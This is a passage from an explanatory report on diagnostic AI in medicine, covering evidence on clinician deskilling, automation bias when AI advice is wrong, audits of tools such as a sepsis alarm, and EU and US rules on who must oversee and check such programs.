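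In radiology, *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) describes eight residents who scored the severity of disease on 150 chest X-rays, with no AI, with AI on demand, and with AI built into the task. They made smaller errors with AI and agreed with each other more. These improvements don't show whether the residents learned to score X-rays better without AI.

### How strong is the evidence?

There is little direct evidence on unaided skill outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses in any specialty. Of the nine main studies in the resulting review, only the Polish colonoscopy study measures unaided skill after a period of AI use. Sánchez chose studies by judgement and did not try to include everything, so the review may have missed others. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result that rests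 on a single study or on a design that doesn't rule out other explanations.

Research on other technologies is mixed. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite evidence that automation has weakened airline pilots' manual flying. But Margondai and colleagues interpret the aviation research as showing that manual skills mostly survive, while pilots get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. They also cite two reviews of classroom studies in which pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. Spotting a polyp on a moving screen isn't much like flying or arithmetic, so these comparisons are only a rough guide.

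The evidence that experienced endoscopists do worse on non-AI days is weak, but it should be taken seriously because the drop was large and has a plausible explanation. There is no good evidence that the loss lasts after the AI is removed. The Norwegian results make a lasting loss of much more than five points unlikely after a few months of use, but they can't exclude a smaller one and don't show what happens after ten years. The evidence that AI improves unaided skill is no stronger than the evidence that it damages it. Never-skilling, in which trainees who learn with AI never develop the skill themselves, is a reasonable fear, but there is almost no direct evidence either way, and the little there is from colonoscopy points against it.

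A decisive study would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group, several times as many as Budzyń and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 28 to 25 percent. It would need even more because results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. Such a trial could separate the effect of AI from the effect of time, which none of the colonoscopy studies so far has done.

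## Can clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes?

Being able to read an image unaided matters even when clinicians use AI, because without that skill they have little basis for overruling a program's misreading. The skill may not be enough, since printed ECG readings seem to have led residents into errors they would not have made alone. Newer AI might mislead experienced radiologists in the same way.

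### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that clinicians and AI work well together comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a screening method in which an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at each image without the marks. They knew its score from the start, however, and were instructed to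 recall the women with the top 1 percent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the trial's final result from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

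| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **Women recalled who had no cancer** | 772 | 765 |
| **Interval cancers** | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers matters less if many of them would never have caused harm, so the researchers chose interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, as their main measure. They decided beforehand to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers with AI than without it. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the worst plausible result was an 18 percent increase, just inside the limit. The trial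 shows that AI support was acceptably safe on this measure, but it doesn't show that AI prevented any interval cancers.

MASAI tested one program, and 16 radiologists at a single unit in Malmö did all the reading. The researchers didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. Other prospective studies have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 14 percent, and another trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI left detection about the same. None of these results suggests that adding AI makes screening worse.

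### What a better average can hide

A trial can show that radiologists do better with AI even if they never correct its mistakes. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer. A radiologist working alone finds 74 of the cancers, while the program marks 85. If the radiologist then recalls every woman the program marks and nobody else, she finds 85 cancers, and a trial would count this as a success.

But she caught none of the 15 cancers that the program missed. If she is as good at finding those as the ones it marks, she would have found about 11 of them without the program. It helped her find 22 other cancers that she would have overlooked.

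The Swedish radiologists surely didn't follow the program as uncritically as this, since they first read each image without its marks. But the detection rates alone don't show how often they overruled the program when it was wrong. To measure that, researchers have to know which of its outputs are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to choose or plant the errors themselves.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

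Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023, before most of the present evidence existed. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI program. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

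| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares results with good and bad advice but doesn't show results without advice. Good advice presumably raised the scores in the first column, so the wrong suggestions probably did less harm than the gap between the columns implies. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Most importantly, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of programs in clinical use, and no patient would suffer if a radiologist was careless in the study.

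Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a computer.

A program can also err by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the British breast-screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers looked at 60 mammograms without AI, then at the same 60 with a commercial program six weeks later, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers had picked the cases so that the program missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

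A typical reader found about ten of those 14 cancers without AI (a median sensitivity of 71 percent), but only five or six (39 percent) when using the program, which had marked nothing. The readers also moved their eyes slightly less often on these images.

On 14 normal mammograms where the program raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent when using the program, up from 21 percent without it. The program's scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case where the highest mark scored only 35 out of 100 and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. But the readers would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women if they had become less willing to recall anyone. Everyone did the unaided reading first, so the study can't entirely rule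 out such a change, though 32 percentage points would be a very large drop to explain this way.

Missing marks are probably harder to handle than false ones because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, but to check an unmarked image she has to search all of it, which is the work the program was supposed to reduce. People also tend to correct an AI's errors less often when doing so takes extra effort, as participants did in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

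### Looking first, and looking at heatmaps

Asking radiologists to make up their minds before they see the AI's answer, as they partly did in MASAI, may do little to protect them from its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before reading the image, they followed it 36 percent of the time. When they read the image first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice 34 percent of the time.

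Reading first therefore did very little to stop them from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers still recommend it, with decent reason, because a hospital that records the first answer can later see which way people changed their minds.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that influenced the AI most, seemed to help more. With them, radiologists followed altered advice about 17 or 18 percent of the time, whether they saw the advice before or after their own reading. But the heatmaps always came in the third session, when the radiologists were seeing the same 200 mammograms for the third time, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice. This is compatible with the mammogram result, since the heatmaps halved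 the error rate but did not eliminate the errors.

Experience again gave partial protection in Milan. When radiologists saw wrong advice first, the least experienced pair followed it 42 percent of the time and the most experienced pair 30 percent, though with only two people in each group the difference might not mean much. Experienced clinicians may also check differently. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use a program that predicts patients' risks. The senior ones looked for faults in its predictions and examined the data behind them, while the juniors used the program more to organise their thinking. Overall accuracy was about the same as without the program, so the extra questioning had no obvious benefit in this small group.

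A clinician can also read an image correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents saw a wrong risk estimate, chose a BI-RADS category, and then recommended what to do for the patient. In 19 percent of the cases where they chose the right category, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate, which scoring only the categories would not have shown.

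### Does training in AI help?

In a trial first reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training included how to evaluate a model's output critically, so these physicians might be expected to be better than most at catching its mistakes.

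Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got its unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the physicians looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given the AI system's real suggestions averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound suggestions for three of them. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three cases, the difference on those cases was about twice as large.

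The training didn't fully protect these physicians from the AI system's mistakes, but it may still have helped. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell.

A follow-up trial tested case-by-case warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light showing how reliable each suggestion was likely to be. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

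Three other language models produced the traffic light, so machines did part of the checking. This should work well on planted errors, which the other models are unlikely to share, but less well on a rare disease that all the models tend to overlook, because the light would stay green.

Physicians can weaken their own check on a chatbot by telling it what they think before asking for its opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of language models on 61 difficult published cases. When the researchers added a clinician's notes that left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o was affected most, with a drop of almost 30 points, while some models that reasoned more before answering hardly changed. A physician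 who shares a wrong hunch and gets it back from the chatbot may mistake this for independent confirmation.

Rejecting all of an AI system's advice would be no better. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through hard written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access apparently ignored or never obtained much of its correct advice. In a 2026 trial cited by *AI Consilium*, physicians improved with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they didn't clearly beat the AI working alone. A good case check has to tell right advice from wrong, and so far physicians seem to accept some wrong advice and reject some that is right.

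### Mistakes that nobody planted

Studies that plant errors in an AI program's output show that clinicians can be misled, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because real programs make fewer and different errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that was closer to ordinary practice. Pathologists diagnosed lung specimens with and without an AI program, and the researchers left its mistakes as they were.

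The program was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In those 120, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis 26 times and the same wrong diagnosis as the program 93 times. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the program, mostly on hard specimens, so the shared errors are weaker evidence of automation bias than they first appear. Pathologists went from right to wrong in only 12 readings and from wrong to right in 477.

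On these figures, AI was clearly worth using, but pathologists caught barely a fifth of its mistakes. They also gave up at least 30 percent of their correct initial answers, since at most 39 of the 120 readings could have started out right and they reversed 12 of those. That is close to the rate in Milan, though pathologists who see a slide twice sometimes change their minds even without AI.

Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't appear to make the bias more common, though the experiment may have had too few cases to detect an increase. It did seem to make pathologists' errors more severe, which matters because hospitals that buy AI are usually short of time.

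Almost all this evidence is about doctors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested how sonographers respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan. This gap is unfortunate because ultrasound depends so much on the operator.

### Eight cancers a year

People usually learn to distrust a tool by seeing it fail, but breast screening gives radiologists few chances to do so. Of the 16 radiologists in the MASAI trial, 12 read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At the rates in the AI-supported group, about 105 women would be recalled from 5,000 screens, and further tests would soon show that 32 of them had cancer and 73 did not. About eight other women would be diagnosed later, some nearly two years after the screening.

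A radiologist therefore gets prompt feedback on about nine false alarms for every miss she hears about late. The misses are also hard to learn from. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. At that rate, a radiologist could look back and see clearly what went wrong in about two cancers a year. Somebody would first have to tell her about each diagnosis, and she would then have to look up the program's output for that mammogram.

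The mammograms that the AI rates as lower risk contain even fewer cancers. In retrospective studies of the version used in MASAI, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had the top risk score. If that held here, the other 4,500 mammograms would contain three or four of the 32 detected cancers, or fewer than one in a thousand. Such rarity may make the reader less alert as well as less informed. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for as it becomes rarer.

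Even with more years of experience, a radiologist couldn't tell from their own cases whether AI changes the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Each arm of MASAI, a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, included more mammograms than one radiologist reads in ten years. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and that difference could still easily be due to chance.

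### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

A system audit pools the cases that individual clinicians see separately. The best-known fault that only such pooling revealed was outside imaging, in the Epic Sepsis Model. This model uses hospital records to predict which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before it had been independently evaluated. Sánchez recounts that in 2021, Wong and colleagues checked its predictions against what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

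They reported an *area under the curve* of 0.63. To see what this means, pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives the first patient the higher score, counting a tie as half:

AUC = P(score with sepsis > score without sepsis) + ½ P(equal scores)

A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. At 0.63, the model would put about 63 of every 100 such pairs in the right order.

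The area under the curve covers every possible setting of the alarm. At the setting Wong and colleagues tested, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and gave no alert for 83 percent of the other patients. Only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The alarm would go off for 22 of them and miss 44, and it would also go off for about 159 stays without sepsis. A hospital could make the alarm more sensitive, but with such a low area under the curve, each extra case caught would bring many more false alarms.

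A doctor who looks after 100 of these patients would get about 18 alerts, examine the patient each time, and correctly conclude that 16 do not have sepsis. She would also treat four or five patients whose sepsis she recognised without an alert. She would probably find the alerts annoying, but hospital alarms often are, and she would not learn from her daily work that the system misses two-thirds of cases. To find that out, somebody has to list every patient with sepsis and check which of them triggered an alert. Calculating the area under the curve also requires the scores of all the patients who never triggered one.

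The study covered a single health system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. Because its performance may vary between sites, each hospital has reason to check how well it works there.

Some faults appear only in a comparison between groups. Sánchez also describes a 2019 audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that selected patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it ranked them as healthier. In a simulation on 49,618 patients' records, ranking people by illness rather than predicted cost raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A doctor seeing one of the excluded patients would have seen a sick person with a low score, which could happen with any imperfect program.

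### What each kind of checking takes

Checking an AI system's answer in a particular case takes diagnostic knowledge. In the 2023 experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones. But the pathologists and the readers in Milan sometimes had the right answer and abandoned it, so clinicians also need some willingness to stand by their own readings.

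Knowing how to operate the machine also helps in catching an AI's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients using an ultrasound machine with built-in AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who held the probe. Five patients are too few to show how large this effect usually is, but someone who knows that an image was hard to get has a reason to doubt the AI's interpretation of it.

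Auditing a system depends mostly on skills other than reading images. Somebody has to save the program's output for every patient, including those it passed as healthy, and record which version produced it. They also have to find out months or years later which patients were ill, decide which groups to compare, and know enough statistics to tell a real change from chance. Skilled image readers can help with part of this, because a biopsy or later diagnosis doesn't settle every case and an expert may have to judge what an old image showed. But they can't make up for missing records. If nobody follows up the patients the program passed as healthy, the hospital can't calculate the program's miss rate.

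## Who is responsible for checking diagnostic AI, and what would keep them able to do it?

Traditionally, nobody has been responsible for following up patients whom a program classified as healthy. A technologist's work normally ends with a good image, and a radiologist's with a signed report. The European Union's AI Act gives hospitals some duties to check the software they use, while American device rules mostly put duties on the manufacturer.

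### What European law requires

The AI Act allows "high-risk" AI systems only if they meet detailed requirements. A diagnostic program is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design such a program so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

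A second set of duties falls on "deployers", which include hospitals. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version before the July 2026 amendments, a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The hospital must also monitor the program. If it has reason to think the program is dangerous, it must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

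Hospitals have some time to prepare. The high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this is a year later than originally planned, and that medical devices stay under these rules despite a proposal to move them to another part of the Act.

Article 26 doesn't specify how a hospital should establish "necessary competence", and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. A hospital could probably comply by naming a licensed radiologist who has taken the supplier's course. The Act's more general duty to teach staff about AI is also weaker than it was. Companies and hospitals once had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but since July 2026 they only have to support its development. *AI literacy*, guidance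 from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual or have the training certified. But it adds that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if somebody is harmed.

The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for a diagnosis.

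### What American rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product rather than the doctor who uses it. For software that helps a clinician diagnose cancer, the federal rules in the eCFR require the manufacturer's labelling to describe the intended user, the recommended training, how to read images with the software, and when it may fail. The rule for computer-aided detection, reproduced by FindLaw, is similar. A manufacturer can satisfy both rules even if a particular radiologist has not read the manual.

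One commenter on the proposed computer-aided detection rule asked for periodic retraining of clinicians and for data on how the software performs after it goes on sale (Federal Register, 2020). The commenter also complained that the proposed rule had no quality assurance requirements to make sure the software kept working as expected. Those additions would have made the rule more like the one for cell screening, under which laboratories must keep testing both their readers and their results.

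Autonomous products, such as the diabetic eye test, can't rely on a reader's competence, so evidence of their accuracy has to come before they are sold. Later mistakes will show up mainly in audits.

The FDA has also insisted on checking radiology software that assists doctors before it is sold. In October 2025 a petitioner asked the agency to exempt several kinds of this software from premarket review, under certain conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after a sale. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* counts at least 255 radiology AI products that the FDA cleared in 2025. If the FDA doubts that anyone can reliably catch a bad product once hospitals are using it, the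 agency has good reason to keep premarket review.

American and European rules thus have much the same gap. They require somebody to describe the right training or choose a competent person, but their provisions on AI don't require whoever checks the program to show that they can catch its mistakes.

### Who does the audit?

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, divides the work of governing medical AI into three levels. Central bodies such as the FDA can check that a product works at all. A hospital has to check that the product works with its own patients and scanners. The clinician is left to judge whether it works for a particular patient.

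The hospital is mainly responsible for the system audit, but no occupation there can do it alone. Informatics staff can save the program's outputs and match them with later diagnoses. Technologists know when the department replaced a scanner or changed how it takes images. A medical physicist can test whether a change in the images explains a change in the results, and a radiologist has to look at the old images and decide what a reader could reasonably have seen. The supplier knows what it changed in the last update, but has an obvious interest in the audit's conclusion.

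However, researchers carried out the audits that exposed the best-known faults. Wong and colleagues found the weakness in the sepsis alarm, Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias against Black patients, and Swedish researchers found how many wrong heart-rhythm diagnoses doctors had left uncorrected. Researchers publish more than hospital departments do, so routine audits may be less visible. But staff at the Danish knee clinic who suspected a fault asked the developer to explain it, which is a poor substitute for having their own figures.

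The easiest audit compares the program's output with the report that a doctor signed. It needs no follow-up and can run every night, but it can't detect a mistake that the doctor shared. In the randomised trial of AI for lung pathology, the program was wrong in 120 readings, and in 93 of them the pathologist finished with the same wrong diagnosis. This audit would have found only the other 27.

A better audit has to wait until patients' true diagnoses are known, so it needs old records. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep a program's automatic logs for a period suited to the program's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be far too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could later discover the cancer and have no record of the program's result for the mammogram.

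### The case against the clinician in the loop

Many rules and guidelines require a clinician to review the AI's output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement called "clinician in the loop". Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop* on the BMJ's Future Health site, considers this a flawed solution that shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

In the article's example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to reassure the patient and record why she is forgoing the biopsy, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

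The arrangement assumes that a doctor can look after patients and also reliably catch a complex program's errors, an assumption Toro-Tobon calls fragile. Clinicians are already short of time and attention. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that if a program is rarely wrong, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors that do occur. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a forum post, quotes a viewpoint in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call the resulting oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

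Experiments with planted errors support the criticism. Even very experienced mammogram readers erred more than half the time when the suggested category was wrong. The criticism also fits how hospitals buy software, since a hospital that buys a program to save time is unlikely to leave the radiologist enough time to repeat the program's work.

Critics disagree about whether to repair the clinician's role or reduce it. Davy van de Sande and two colleagues want to repair it, and their commentary, described in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists four conditions for a doctor's judgement to protect anyone: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. The law professor Nicholson Price would reduce the role. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants hospitals and regulators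 to give clinicians clear, limited tasks in the short term, with training and continuing support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that works without constant supervision, partly because staff in the places with the fewest resources have the least time to supervise it.

Price's longer-term idea suits the diabetic eye test, which has one narrow purpose, better than it suits a chest X-ray. But evaluating a program on its own would be useful even where a doctor stays in charge, because a doctor who knows how often the program fails by itself has some basis for deciding how carefully to check.

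### What the clinician adds

The best argument for keeping the clinician is that even a partial check can catch errors before they harm the patient. If a program mistakes a surgical scar for a tumour, only someone who knows about the patient's operation can prevent an unnecessary biopsy. An audit may not find the problem until the following year. In Sweden, doctors who reviewed a program's readings of heart tracings corrected 53 of its 89 wrong diagnoses.

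Patients also seem to want a doctor involved. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) cites a large multinational survey in which patients consistently preferred a clinician to lead the diagnosis when AI was involved. Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal disputes, acknowledges that most current frameworks, including its own, have a clinician validate and sign off the output.

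Liability gives the clinician who signs a personal reason to look carefully, which is an advantage over a committee that reviews statistics. In the United States, an injured patient can claim that a physician failed to meet professional standards of skill and diligence, using medical records, professional guidelines and expert testimony as evidence.

However, liability may encourage the wrong sort of caution. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about an imagined AI tool for recommending drugs. They wanted to use it to help patients and colleagues, but would have avoided its output because they were unsure of their legal position. The study was small and wasn't about diagnosis, where a program may mark the image whether or not the doctor asked it to. Mansi and colleagues also note that, for malpractice law in general, it isn't clear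 that legal pressure improves care.

Fear of a lawsuit probably makes a diagnostic AI's false alarms harder to dismiss. A radiologist who ignores a mark leaves a record that could be used against her in court, while one who orders another test is fairly safe. If the program marks nothing and the radiologist also misses the cancer, she can point out that the program missed it too. Liability would therefore give radiologists the least incentive to catch cancers the program leaves unmarked, which are also the errors that British readers found hardest to catch.

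Making doctors liable for a program's mistakes doesn't guarantee any of the four conditions in the commentary by van de Sande and his colleagues. A doctor can be fully responsible for those mistakes without having time to check the program or any information on how it fails. If hospitals rely on clinicians to check these programs, they have to keep them able to do it, and people have suggested several ways of doing so.

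### Practising with the AI switched off

The most direct remedy is to have clinicians do some of their work without AI. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling*, advice last reviewed in 2023, suggests that staff might handle a proportion of cases manually, to keep their skills and to compare the AI with people on current patients. Ong and colleagues propose a quota of such cases. They also propose "surprise breaks" from AI to test whether a department can still work safely.

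The patients in the quota lose whatever benefit the AI brings. Suppose a breast-screening service with 50,000 women a year reads a tenth of its mammograms with two radiologists and no AI. Based on the Swedish trial's figures, screening would find about seven fewer cancers among those 5,000 women, and radiologists would do about 4,600 extra readings. Some other trials suggest that the AI's real advantage is smaller, which would make the loss smaller too.

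It isn't clear how much unaided work is enough. At the four Polish centres, endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the drop, even that much unaided practice didn't prevent it. In Yokohama, where the hospital had AI in half the rooms, unaided detection didn't decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice, and a hospital would need that comparison before setting a quota.

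Unaided cases also measure skill, but slowly. An endoscopist who does 500 colonoscopies a year, a tenth of them unaided, has only 50 unaided results. At a detection rate of 28 percent, chance alone typically moves the result by about six percentage points, as much as the drop seen in Poland. Twenty such endoscopists together would have 1,000 unaided examinations a year, enough for a department to notice a six-point fall from one year to the next, but not to tell whose skill had slipped.

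### Writing down an answer first

A hospital can have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. Every case then provides some unaided practice and a measurement of unaided skill, without depriving anyone of the AI. Health Education England also raises this possibility, calling it "blinding" clinicians to the AI.

In the Milan experiment, this hardly protected radiologists from wrong advice. The experiment tested only six people, but there is no reason to expect much more protection from a rule that lets clinicians change their minds freely. The record is more useful, because it can show which clinicians often give up correct answers.

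Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of complacency. Agreement alone is hard to interpret. The lung pathology program was wrong in 2.3 percent of readings, so a perfect pathologist would agree with it 97.7 percent of the time, and one who accepted everything would agree 100 percent. The two would differ in only 23 of 1,000 cases. If a hospital kept clinicians' first answers on file, it could look directly at the cases where someone switched.

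A proper first reading takes as long as reading without AI, so a department that bought the program to save radiologists' time would save little. Clinicians might also rush their first answer because they know the AI will help afterward, and the hospital would then mistake haste for lost skill.

### Planting errors on purpose

Another idea is to slip cases with a known wrong AI output into daily work and see who notices. Ong and colleagues recommend doing this in simulations, then discussing what each person trusted and why. This would give clinicians quick feedback, which they rarely get from a program's real misses.

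Planted cases might also keep people alert, because they make errors a little less rare. The experiments with wrong advice on mammograms don't show whether this works, because they measured only how readers responded to planted errors at the time. They didn't follow the readers afterward to see whether being fooled had made them more careful.

A hospital would need many planted cases to judge an individual radiologist. If she read 20 in a year and caught 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 percent. Four hundred planted cases spread over 20 radiologists would give the department's rate to within about five percentage points either way. Planting cases among those of real patients also requires a dependable way of removing them afterwards, so that nobody receives a letter about an invented tumour. A separate session with old images would be safer, but readers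 would know they were being tested, as cytotechnologists do in their yearly slide test.

### Minimum volumes when AI removes the reading

Some services try to protect skill by requiring clinicians to read a minimum number of images. American mammography regulations require doctors to have read at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months, an average of 480 a year. In England, readers of screening mammograms must read at least 5,000 a year. Such rules are easy to enforce because they only require counting, but they don't measure how well anyone reads, and a glance at an image that the AI has marked as safe counts as much as a careful reading.

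A high minimum number of readings per radiologist is harder to meet when AI reduces the amount of reading. Suppose a service has 20 radiologists who each read 5,000 mammograms a year, or 100,000 readings in all. If AI support cuts the reading by 44 percent, as in the Swedish trial, 56,000 remain. If the service spreads these evenly, each radiologist reads 2,800 and misses the minimum. It can instead give 5,000 each to 11 radiologists, but then the other nine stop reading mammograms. This keeps the 11 in practice but leaves the service more vulnerable if some of them leave or the AI has to be switched off.

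The American minimum is so low that the same cut would rarely matter. Usually, only one person reads an American mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to remove. The problem would arise there only if AI began to read some mammograms alone.

But the number of readings may be the wrong thing to protect. In the Swedish trial, AI mainly removed second readings of mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer. If about 88 percent of the detected cancers had the top risk score, as earlier studies of the program suggest, two radiologists still read most of the mammograms with detected cancers. A radiologist who went from 5,000 standard readings to 2,800 with AI would see about 29 of the cancers that screening detected instead of about 24, so she would lose practice mostly on normal mammograms.

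That practice has some value, because a reader who sees less of the ordinary variation may recall more healthy women. Radiologists may also learn less from cancers that a program has already flagged than from finding them unaided. A service could lower the minimum number of readings and require some of them to be unaided, or it could let radiologists count old test images with known outcomes toward the minimum. The test images would give better feedback than most daily work, since readers could learn at once what they had missed, but reading them would use hours that the AI was supposed to save.

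### A curriculum for endoscopists

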